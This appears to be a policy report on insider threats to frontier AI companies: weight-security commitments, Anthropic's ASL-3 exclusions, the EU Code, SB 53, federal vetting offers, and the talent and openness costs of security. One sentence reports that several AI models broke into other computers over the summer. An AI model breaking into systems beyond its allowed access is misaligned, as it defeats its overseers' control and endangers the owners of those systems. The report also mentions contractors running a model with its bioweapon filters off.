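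Google DeepMind recommends RAND's security level 2 (SL2) for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks. RAND's definition of SL2 doesn't cover insider threats, so such a model could meet Google's standard with little protection against the engineers who work on it. Google DeepMind recommends SL3 and SL4 only for models that can greatly speed up or automate AI research.

xAI's wording would cover an employee who steals for a rival but not one who works for a foreign government. The company published it in the same month that it sued Xuechen Li. Meta's limit applies directly to insiders, but a "core research team" could mean 20 people or 500. None of the five companies commits to a maximum number of people who can reach the weights.

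### Anthropic's promises about its own staff

Anthropic has published the most about insiders, which also makes the gaps easier to find. In October 2024 it described its plans for ASL-3, the set of protections it now applies to its most capable models. Its list of planned measures, which it called non-binding, included several clearance levels for staff, a program to encourage employees to report insider risks, fake model weights as bait for thieves, and regular sweeps for hidden surveillance devices (Anthropic, 2026). Such a sweep might have found the recorder that was later discovered behind a television at OpenAI.

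Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 standard in May 2025, eight days before putting it into effect. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded every state-compromised insider and every "sophisticated" insider, meaning anyone who has or can request access to systems that process weights.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still includes the company's reasons for the change. ASL-3 is mainly meant to stop people from using a model to make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic argued that this danger arises when large numbers of users reach an unguarded model, and that a trick that defeats the safeguards is more likely to cause this than theft is. It added that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly affect the risk.

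The small number of employees able to steal the weights doesn't limit the harm if one of them does. A single employee who published the weights would give a model without safeguards to everyone with enough computing power to run it, though Anthropic may be right that this is unlikely.

Since February 2026 the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations alone. It argues that if one careful company stopped to improve its protections, less careful ones would carry on and set the pace. The recommendations set a much higher standard for protection against insiders. Once a company's models can automate AI research, the company should be able to show that even malicious employees with the most access would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic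 says the controls must restrain the chief executive too.

Anthropic plans to keep central records of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for signs of trouble, including "concerning behavior by insiders". Its target date is 1 January 2027. The company also thinks it plausible that its models could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, so even if the monitoring is ready on time, it may have been in use for only weeks when the company needs it most.

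Vetting has had a lower priority at Anthropic. Its *Previous goals* (2026) shows that in February the company listed a trial of continuous vetting for high-risk jobs among seven candidate security projects. By April it had started two projects, an isolated research environment and a way to verify which model produced an answer. The vetting trial never became a public goal, though Anthropic may still vet these employees in some other way.

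Anthropic's chief executive and "Responsible Scaling Officer" approve the company's periodic risk reports, then send them to the board and to a trust that helps oversee the company. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the protections work. Anthropic must also get a full outside review of a risk report if the report covers models that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The policy requires those reviewers to have expertise in testing models for dangerous abilities, but not in insider threats.

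Employees provide another check, because they can compare the full report with the public one. Anthropic used to guarantee the full report to all staff with regular clearance, but in July it reduced that guarantee to at least 200 people. It cited the company's growth and the need to compartmentalize very sensitive information. The change makes a leak less likely, but it leaves fewer people able to notice if the public version is misleading.

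Promises about weights also don't cover other kinds of misuse, such as the contractors' unauthorized use of Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. By then the access route had been open for several weeks.

### Whether ASL-3 covered staff at cloud providers

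Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) promised protection against "corporate espionage teams" but excluded sophisticated insiders from that promise. Anthropic runs its models partly in data centers that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also build or sell AI, and a critic argued in an online debate that this breached the policy.

The critic took "insider" to mean someone who works for Anthropic, or at most one of its contractors. On that reading, a team of spies at a cloud company is an outside threat, and the policy covers it. An executive there could give the team almost unlimited physical access to the servers, and the critic thought a moderately skilled team could then extract the weights.

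An Anthropic employee replied that the term "insider" normally covers anyone with authorized access, regardless of employer, and cited a definition from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The employee saw no reason to treat trusted people at a partner differently from those at Anthropic. The critic objected that this could exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the standard, when readers would have expected it to exclude 50 to 100.

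The employee then narrowed the exclusion to people with authorized access to the weights themselves. That brought the two sides closer than they had seemed:

| Person | Critic's reading | Anthropic employee's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic engineer who can request access to the weights | Excluded | Excluded |
| Cloud technician who can touch the server but has no authorized access to the weights | Covered | Covered |
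| Cloud company's staff with authorized access to the weights | Covered | Excluded |

The employee's reading doesn't match what Anthropic wrote, though it is sensible as security policy. The policy defined a sophisticated insider by access to "systems that process model weights", and a technician who can reach the server seems to have that access. The employee was not sure why the company had chosen those words. The critic's reading also has a weakness, because security specialists commonly count partners as insiders, as RAND does.

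Both sides eventually agreed that the technician was covered, but they still disagreed about whether the protection worked. The employee had the impression that Anthropic was well protected against such people. Another participant described Amazon's Nitro servers, which are designed so that Amazon's own staff can't read customers' data, and cited an outside review that found no gaps. The critic answered that people with physical access to hardware have a long record of defeating such designs. The cheap attack on Intel and AMD systems described earlier supports the critic's general point, but it doesn't show that anyone can break Nitro.

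Nobody in the debate produced evidence of an attempted theft. The critic guessed there was about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would think a theft worth the risk within a year. Others thought that was far too high, because stealing from a customer would be a serious crime.

In version 3, Anthropic rewrote the policy without the disputed passage instead of clarifying the definition. The company now considers a fixed list of required controls too rigid for future models. It prefers to describe what a developer should be able to argue about the risk, and which attackers that argument should address. This avoids badly worded promises, but it also leaves critics with fewer specific commitments to check.

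### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the models and their physical infrastructure. The law presumes a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations. It applies to American companies that sell in Europe, wherever their staff work.

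The Act doesn't define "adequate" for insiders. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025, does so in its safety and security chapter. A company that signs must set a security goal that specifies which attackers it intends to withstand, including insiders. ASL-3, by contrast, left out the insiders with the most access.

The chapter's main measures on insiders are:

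- background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control access to them
- training for staff in how to recognize and report insider threats
- a register of every device and location that stores the weights
- reviews, at least every six months, of who is authorized to reach them
- limits on physical access to data centers and other sensitive workplaces

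The background-check rule covers the administrators who manage permissions, but it doesn't specify how thorough the check must be. A search of one country's criminal records might satisfy it, even for someone who has lived there for only a year. National privacy law still limits what a company may ask.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta is still bound by the Act and has to show in some other way that its security is adequate. Signatories can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim.

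Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million. Signatories must report a serious security breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days of learning about it.

### California's SB 53

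SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorized changes or transfers "by internal or external parties". "Internal parties" plainly includes employees. The law applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, is above $500 million.

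It doesn't set a minimum standard for these protections, so a company could comply by giving a short, accurate description of weak controls. The company can also leave out details that would endanger its trade secrets or security, though it has to give the reason for each omission as far as it safely can.

Once a company publishes its framework, SB 53 requires the company to follow it. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for a false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. A specific promise to vet everyone with access to the model weights would therefore create a legal duty, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep such promises vague. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

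The framework that SB 53 enforces may not be the one people usually discuss. Anthropic, for example, says in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it handles SB 53's requirements in separate documents, so breaking a promise that appears only in the policy would not automatically break the law.

SB 53 has weaker rules on reporting incidents than the EU Code. If a signatory to the EU Code discovered that an engineer had copied an unreleased model and sold it abroad a month earlier, it would have five days to report the theft. Under SB 53, the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so the company might not have to report it until somebody used the model to hurt people. Apart from its reporting rules and its protections for whistleblowers, SB 53 leaves the treatment of staff to each company. Both SB 53 and the EU Code concentrate on weights,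 so neither does much about the theft of a training recipe.

### Federal offers of help

The federal government has mostly offered companies help with insiders instead of setting rules. Section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs the Departments of War and Energy, the director of national intelligence and the National Security Agency to form partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days. The partnerships "may include" sharing intelligence about threats, testing defenses together and "assisting with personnel vetting". The law firm Crowell & Moring stresses that the arrangement is voluntary.

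A company can decline the partnership, and an agency can form one that leaves out vetting. The memorandum depends on available funding and gives companies no right they could enforce in court. It also gives agencies no new legal power, so the usual limits on who can hold a clearance still apply. Within existing privacy and secrecy laws, agencies could share a warning about a particular applicant or advise on how to screen for foreign influence.

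The 120 days ran out by the end of October 2026. The memorandum doesn't require agencies to announce the partnerships, so a company could be getting help with vetting without its staff or the public knowing. It also doesn't specify which jobs the vetting would cover, whether it would include staff in London or Bengaluru, or what happens to an employee who fails.

A separate executive order of 2 June directed agencies to design a voluntary system for examining new models before release. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes government access for up to 30 days, subject to protections against insider risk. These protections matter because every official with access to an unreleased model is another potential insider.

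The White House discussed the resulting framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August but had no plans to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Two days later, Fortune (2026) relayed an Axios account of the framework. According to that account, during the review, models would stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Fortune took this to mean the company's own employees.

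If so, this is the most direct federal measure on insiders, and it would limit access by role instead of nationality, unlike the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June. But the review is voluntary, and the limits might last only 30 days. Outsiders can't check whether remote staff face stricter rules than office staff. On 9 September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still asking the president to publish the text.

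### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Nvidia and the five companies in the table of frameworks signed a voluntary accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to put "robust internal controls" in place, have an independent auditor assess them, and set up a board committee to consider the results.

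These steps don't include staff vetting. The summary in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also lists protections against "unintended system access". That phrase probably refers to AI models breaking into other computers, as several had done over the summer, rather than to access by people.

The audits could still help with insider risk. An auditor could compare the list of people who should be able to copy the weights with the list of people who actually can, then ask a tester with an ordinary staff account to try copying them. But the term "internal controls" is vague enough for a company to leave insider risk out of the audit. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court. The text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

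The companies' promises are in an industry accord that came out on the same day as an executive order. The vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

Trump also planned a committee of about ten people to monitor the arrangement, and said he would name someone to oversee it. The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Under NSPM-11, Clayton's office is also among those that must offer companies help with security. His dual role could make it easier to connect the audits with the offer of vetting, but NSPM-11 doesn't give him the power to make a private company accept the audits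 or the vetting.

### Which duties are binding

In the table, "disclosed" means that the law requires a company to publish what it does but lets the company choose the measure.

| Duty | Status | Who has it | Remote and foreign staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search development records for concerning behavior by insiders | Voluntary | Anthropic, by January 2027 | No separate rule |
| Check the background of people who could reach unreleased weights | Voluntary, as a way to meet the EU's legal duty | Signatories of the EU Code | Includes contractors; no rule for records from abroad |
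| Provide adequate security for models and infrastructure | Legally required | Providers of the most capable models in the EU | Unmentioned |
| Publish how the company protects unreleased weights from internal parties | Disclosed | Large developers under SB 53 | Unmentioned |
| Follow the published framework | Legally required | Large developers under SB 53 | Only if the company includes them |
| Accept government help with vetting | Voluntary | Companies that agree under NSPM-11 | Unmentioned |
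| Limit employees' access during federal review | Voluntary, as reported | Companies that submit a model | Unknown, because the text is secret |
| Have an outside auditor assess internal controls | Voluntary | Signatories of the September accord | Absent from the reported steps |

Most of these duties apply to remote and foreign staff in the same way as to everyone else, which is fair and often enough. An access limit, for example, doesn't need a special clause for an engineer in Toronto. But the lack of specific rules matters when a measure works less well at a distance. Background checks are less effective for people who have lived abroad, and restricting entry to a data center doesn't affect an administrator who logs in from a hotel.

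A company could use SB 53 to close part of this gap without waiting for a new law. Its framework could state which jobs staff may not do from home or while travelling, and how the company checks people whose records are in other countries. California could then enforce those promises, including those that cover employees who have never worked in the state.

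## What security costs in talent and openness

Vetting, access limits and rules about where people work can drive researchers away or slow down those who stay. The loss could be large, because about two-thirds of the leading AI researchers in the United States earned their first degree in another country.

### Where leading AI researchers train and work

That estimate relies on the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026. NeurIPS 2025, a top AI conference, accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors, and Ma and Yang traced the careers of more than 10,000 of those people. They count people as coming from the country where they earned their first degree.

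| Share of leading researchers | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 46% | 57% |
| Working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Working in China, among those with a Chinese first degree | 57% | 69% |

Only 13% of the 2025 group took their first degree in the United States, and 89% of them work there. They make up about a third of the researchers working in the country (0.13 × 0.89 / 0.34). In a separate sample of 600 papers, The Economist similarly found that about 35% of authors at American institutions had an American first degree, and about as many had a Chinese one. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* gives 38% for the Chinese share in 2022, from an older study. These studies use different samples, so differences of a few points between them mean little.

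A first degree shows where someone studied at about the age of 20, not their current citizenship. Conference authors also differ from the staff of frontier companies, which publish less. The Economist looked at 483 people whom OpenAI credited for its GPT-5 model and found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution, but the list included marketing and design staff. A leaked list of the first researchers at Meta's "superintelligence lab" described half as being from China. No company has published how many of its researchers are citizens of each country, which is the figure needed to work out how many a nationality rule would affect.

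Chinese AI researchers who already have jobs in the United States have mostly stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later 87 were still there, ten had gone to Chinese institutions and three were elsewhere. But The Economist found that the share of Chinese conference authors with a foreign graduate degree who had returned to China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. The Economist's figures include people who went home straight after graduating, so the United States seems to be losing newcomers more than established researchers.

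China is also trying to attract foreigners with a visa for scientists and generous grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). It has had little success so far. Ma and Yang counted 30 researchers of Chinese origin working in the United States for every one of American origin working in China, down from 46 in 2022.

Researchers whom American companies turn away can work for competitors. Yang Zhilin earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, returned to China and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Chinese companies can also manage without returnees. A Hoover Institution analysis of papers by the Chinese company DeepSeek found that 145 of the 271 authors with known affiliations had spent their entire careers at Chinese institutions. Excluding Chinese researchers from American companies would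 therefore not stop China from building strong models, and would give Chinese companies more people to hire.

### Visas and foreign offices

Many foreign engineers work in the United States on an H-1B, an employer-sponsored visa for graduates with specialized knowledge. It lasts three years and can be extended for three more. Technology companies are its biggest users, according to JURIST's *US appeals court continues ban on $100K fee for H-1B visas* (2026). Congress allows 65,000 of these visas a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced American degrees, and a lottery decides who may apply.

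In September 2025 President Trump announced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B workers. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the government later clarified that people already in the country could switch to the visa without paying. A judge in Washington upheld the fee that December, but another federal court struck it down in 2026, and in July an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling. Brown Immigration Law's *President Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Fee Proclamation Through 2027* (2025), which the firm keeps updating, reports that Trump has extended the policy to September 2027 but that courts were still blocking it on 21 September 2026. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration has also proposed a $103,265 fee through an ordinary regulation.

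A frontier AI company could afford either fee for a researcher. Spread over three years, $100,000 is about 3% of the pay of someone who earns $1 million a year and 22% of the pay of an engineer who earns $150,000. For top researchers, the lottery and the uncertainty are bigger obstacles, because a candidate with other offers may not wait a year to learn whether they can move.

A company that can't get a US visa for someone can still hire them at a foreign office. The economist Britta Glennon found that American multinationals hired about 0.4 people abroad for each H-1B visa they failed to obtain, and the most international companies hired about 0.9. Her data predate the current AI boom, but an AI company with offices in London and Toronto has the same option.

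Visa limits can therefore work against the security aims that people sometimes give for them. The researcher still joins the company, but works where another government controls the police and American investigators have less reach. Ma, by contrast, urges the United States to repeal a first-term Trump order that restricts the entry of Chinese graduate students, in a *Washington Post* article relayed by 凤凰网's Chinese news report *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026).

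### What the China Initiative did to scientists

The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in 2018 to fight economic espionage. It caught at least one spy, Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer convicted in 2021 of trying to steal aircraft-engine technology. But much of its work concerned university scientists who had not declared Chinese posts or funding on grant applications. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin et al., 2022) reports that the government openly investigated about 150 academics and charged about two dozen. *MIT Technology Review* counted 77 cases of all kinds by late 2021, only 19 of which included charges under the main federal law against economic espionage and trade-secret theft.

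Many of the academic cases brought under the Justice Department's China Initiative collapsed. The FBI arrested Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, in January 2021. Prosecutors dropped every charge a year later, but by then Chen's laboratory had closed and his research group had dispersed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee after a jury failed to agree. Physics World's *Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome* reports that most of the cases ended in acquittals or hung juries, but fewer cases reached a jury than this suggests. Others ended in convictions. The Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, for example, was convicted of lying about Chinese funding and of tax offenses. The department closed the program in February 2022, citing "perceptions" that it unfairly portrayed people of Chinese origin as disloyal.

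Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in the program's last months. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. These numbers are probably too high. The respondents were not a random sample, and the survey was for an advocacy group that scientists had founded in response to Chen's arrest. Xie and colleagues warn that the likely biases exaggerate the program's effect. Respondents also had other reasons to be afraid. Asked why they felt unsafe, 65% chose anti-Asian hate and violence, almost as many as the 67% who chose government investigations.

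Actual departures are better evidence than stated intentions. Stanford SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?* summarizes a published study that searched publication records for scientists with Chinese surnames who began their careers in the United States and later gave an address abroad. It reports 900 such departures in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021, with a 75% increase after the program began.

Departures had been rising for years before that, so the program can't account for the whole 75%. If the increase runs from 2018 to 2021, about 1,500 scientists left in 2018, and departures had been growing by about 6.6% a year. At that rate, roughly 1,800 would have left in 2021. The program could account for at most the other 800 or so departures that year, and the pandemic and China's growing research budgets must explain some of those. Xie and colleagues note that very few scientists returned to China compared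 with the number who stayed.

Suspicion can also harm the work of people who stay. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, began investigating grant holders' foreign ties. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* found that scientists with past Chinese collaborations then published less in the life sciences and their papers had less impact. Most of the 12 scientists interviewed for the study said the investigations had harmed their research, and two had lost their funding for several years.

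An AI company can't prosecute anyone, and its staff don't depend on federal grants, so these numbers don't predict how many engineers would resign over stricter vetting. But one of the survey's findings applies directly. Of the 445 respondents who intended to avoid federal grants, 84% feared legal liability for a mistake on a form. A company that asks its staff to list their foreign contacts could create the same fear, and frightened staff disclose as little as they can. The company would learn more if it let staff correct omissions without penalty and punished only deliberate lies.

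### Secret patents in the Second World War

Unlike suspicion, which mostly affects particular people, secrecy affects everyone who might have used an idea. The best measurement of this effect is in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022). During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep secret more than 11,000 patent applications in fields such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. Inventors under these orders could not receive a patent for the invention, or disclose it without permission.

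The government canceled nearly all the secrecy orders at once on 30 November 1945. An invention from 1940 could have been secret for about five years, and one from mid-1945 for only a few months. Gross compared each secret patent with ordinary patents from the same field and year, then checked whether the secret ones did worse the longer they had been hidden. This design deals with the problem that officials chose unusually important inventions to keep secret. Gross left out patents from the atomic bomb project because most of them stayed secret after 1945.

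Among companies without wartime research contracts, later patents were nearly 15% more likely to cite a secret invention from 1945 than one from 1940, which had stayed secret longer. The difference was largest in patents filed three or four years afterwards and then faded. Long secrecy seems to have prevented a generation of follow-on inventions, but it did not suppress the ideas permanently.

Companies without a contract were also less likely to patent after the war in fields where the government had made more of their wartime applications secret. For every additional ten percentage points made secret, a company was about four percentage points less likely to patent in that field in the late 1940s. Gross can't tell whether these companies stopped inventing or just stopped applying for patents. Almost none of the new chemical terms in Du Pont's secret patents appeared in its 1944 and 1946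 product catalogs, compared with about 10% of the terms in its other patents.

Patent secrecy orders during the Second World War kept the technology hidden. New technical words from the titles of secret patents did not become more common in books and other patents until 1945. The cost to the whole economy is unknown, and the fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war.

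Gross found no measurable loss of citations for companies with government research contracts. These companies could ask permission to share a secret invention with someone who needed it, such as a military supplier. They also had a customer for their secret work, so the permission may not fully explain the result. Still, the finding is encouraging for an AI company that wants to divide its research into compartments. The damage may depend more on how quickly someone with a good reason can get access than on how many people the company shuts out.

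### The dispute over the Manhattan Project

People who argue about compartmentalization at AI companies often cite the Manhattan Project, where General Leslie Groves wanted each person to know only what their own job required. In his memoirs, he claimed that this made the project more efficient as well as safer, because it kept people to their own tasks.

Many Manhattan Project scientists thought the security rules hurt their work. Edward Condon, the associate director at Los Alamos, resigned in 1943 after about six weeks, largely because of the rules. Leo Szilard, who had helped persuade the US government to look into an atomic bomb, argued that they had delayed it. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, got Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the project, to accept a weekly colloquium where scientists from different groups could discuss the whole problem.

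In the most quoted example of secrecy slowing work, the physicist Richard Feynman recalled that young technicians at Los Alamos ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers were for. They finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them, they finished nine in three months. Feynman also visited the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where he said workers did not know that storing too much of their material in one place could start a nuclear reaction. An AI company could make a similar mistake if one team discovered that a training method produced dangerous behavior but was not allowed to tell another team that used it.

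But Klaus Fuchs spied from inside Los Alamos, the most open part of the Manhattan Project. He worked on the bomb's design and would have known much of what he leaked even without the laboratory's colloquium.

These examples don't measure how much harm the secrecy rules did overall. Feynman's technicians also improved their procedures, so the ninefold gain did not come from openness alone, and nobody can say how long the project would have taken under different rules. The examples do show that the rules did the most harm when they kept technicians and plant workers from learning one fact they needed about the purpose or danger of their work. Los Alamos could give them that fact without giving them the design of the bomb.

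### Whether dispersed teams do better research

Remote and foreign staff may not always be worth the added security risk, because distance may make research worse. A 2023 study of 20 million papers and 4 million patents by Yiling Lin, Carl Benedikt Frey and Lingfei Wu found that teams whose members were in different places were less likely to produce breakthroughs, judged by how later work cited them. But an earlier paper by Frey and Giorgio Presidente found that this disadvantage had disappeared by the 2010s and even reversed. Both studies compare teams that chose to work at a distance with teams that didn't, and a team may choose distance because the right expert lives elsewhere.

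Experiments avoid that problem but cover smaller tasks. Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav had pairs of people invent uses for a product, either in the same room or by video. The video pairs produced fewer ideas but were no worse at picking the best one. Brucks and Levav got a similar result with engineers at a telecoms company. An hour of brainstorming is a small part of training a frontier model, which takes months.

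Data from companies are mixed too. A study of more than 61,000 Microsoft employees in the US found that after the company sent them home to work in 2020, they talked less across groups and formed fewer new connections. At the Chinese travel company Trip.com, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues let a randomly chosen half of about 1,600 staff work from home two days a week. Resignations fell by a third, and performance reviews did not suffer. Those employees still came in the other three days, so the result is weak evidence about engineers who live in another country.

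Together, the studies give no good reason to expect a team to do better research if its members move apart. Dispersal helps mainly because the company can hire or keep people it otherwise couldn't. The fair comparison for a team with a member in Toronto is therefore the same team without that person, or with a local hire in their place. A company that already restricts what its teams share with each other also loses less by letting them disperse, because it has forbidden many of the chance conversations that distance would prevent.

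### Publishing, internal sharing and outside safety research

"Openness" covers three activities with different consequences. One is open publication, which gives an idea to everyone, including rivals. Frontier companies already withhold much of their best work for commercial reasons, so strict security reduces publication only a little further. Strict security can still affect hiring. In a study of job offers to biologists, the economist Scott Stern found that employers who let scientists publish paid about 25% less, which suggests that scientists value publishing and that a secretive employer has to pay them more.

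Security rules do the most harm when they limit sharing inside a company, because colleagues can't build on results they never hear about. Nobody has published a measurement of this loss at an AI company. A company could measure it by tracking how often two teams unknowingly run the same experiment and how long staff wait for access to another team's results. If both numbers rise after the company introduces compartments, the rules are too tight or the approvals too slow.

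Outside safety researchers need access to a model more than they need details of how it was trained. Testing whether a model will help with a biological weapon may require a version without the usual safeguards, and studying its internal workings requires running experiments on the weights. In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors who can only send questions to a model will miss serious problems, and that companies could give them deeper access on secure premises without letting them take anything away. A company that treats outside testers only as a leak risk would reduce its insider risk slightly but lose people who might find a dangerous flaw.

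Safety findings also differ from other research because the public usually benefits when competitors learn them. If a company keeps everything secret by default, these findings stay inside the company unless somebody has the job of releasing them.

### Whether one theft could erase a lead

The main argument for accepting these drawbacks is that a single theft could undo years of work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that disclosing algorithmic insights could erode a technological lead and, in some cases, make dangerous capabilities easier to reach. From 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that stole all the insights from six months of research could train an equally good model with about 40% less computing power.

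Slower research also reduces a company's lead. Suppose a company is six months ahead, and security rules slow its research by 10%. After five years it has lost six months, as much as if a thief had taken everything. But the theft might never happen. If the chance of theft were 5% a year, the chance over five years would be about 23%, and the expected loss would be about 1.4 months. Rules that removed the danger completely would then protect the lead only if they slowed research by less than about 2.3%.

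With a 30% yearly chance of theft, the rules would be worth a slowdown of up to about 8%. The calculation leaves out what a thief might do with a stolen model besides compete. Controls as strict as ISL4 would stop staff from working on protected insights at home. They are easier to justify for the few secrets that could help someone cause mass harm than for everything that gives a company a commercial advantage.

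### The break-even point for a foreign site

Suppose a company is considering a research site abroad that would add $50 million of value a year after costs. A theft of the company's most important secrets would cost it $5 billion. The site is worth opening only if it raises the yearly chance of such a theft by less than one percentage point ($50 million / $5 billion).

If criminals used a stolen model to attack hospitals or power grids, most of the victims would be outside the company. If the theft also cost the public $45 billion, bringing the total to $50 billion, the break-even point would fall to a tenth of a percentage point.

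| Added yearly chance of theft | Site's yearly value to the company | Site's yearly value including the public's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 points | $47.5 million | $25 million |
| 0.1 points | $45 million | $0 |
| 0.4 points | $30 million | −$150 million |
| 1 point | $0 | −$450 million |

Between 0.1 and 1 point, the company profits from the site but society as a whole is worse off. The public may also benefit from the site, for instance if its researchers make models safer. If that benefit were worth $100 million a year, society as a whole would break even at 0.3 points instead of 0.1.

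Better security can make a risky site worth keeping open. Suppose the site adds 0.4 points of risk, and controls costing $10 million a year would cut that to 0.05. The company would buy the controls because they would save it $17.5 million a year in expected losses, and the site would then be worth $15 million a year to the company and the public combined. If the same controls cost $20 million a year, buying them would lose the company $2.5 million a year, although they would save the public more than $150 million. A company that considers only its own losses would then buy them only if a law, an insurer or the threat of liability gave it a reason to.

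All these amounts are invented, and the added risk is the hardest to estimate. Even if a company's foreign sites never had a theft, the company would need about 300 site-years of records to be 95% confident that the yearly chance of a theft at each site was below 1%. With ten sites, collecting those records would take 30 years. Showing that the chance was below 0.1% would take ten times as long.

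The company has more control over how much a thief at the site could take. If the site's staff can access only secrets worth $500 million to the company, its break-even point rises from one percentage point to ten. If they also can't copy model weights or anything else that would help someone cause mass harm, the calculation no longer includes most of the public's $45 billion loss.
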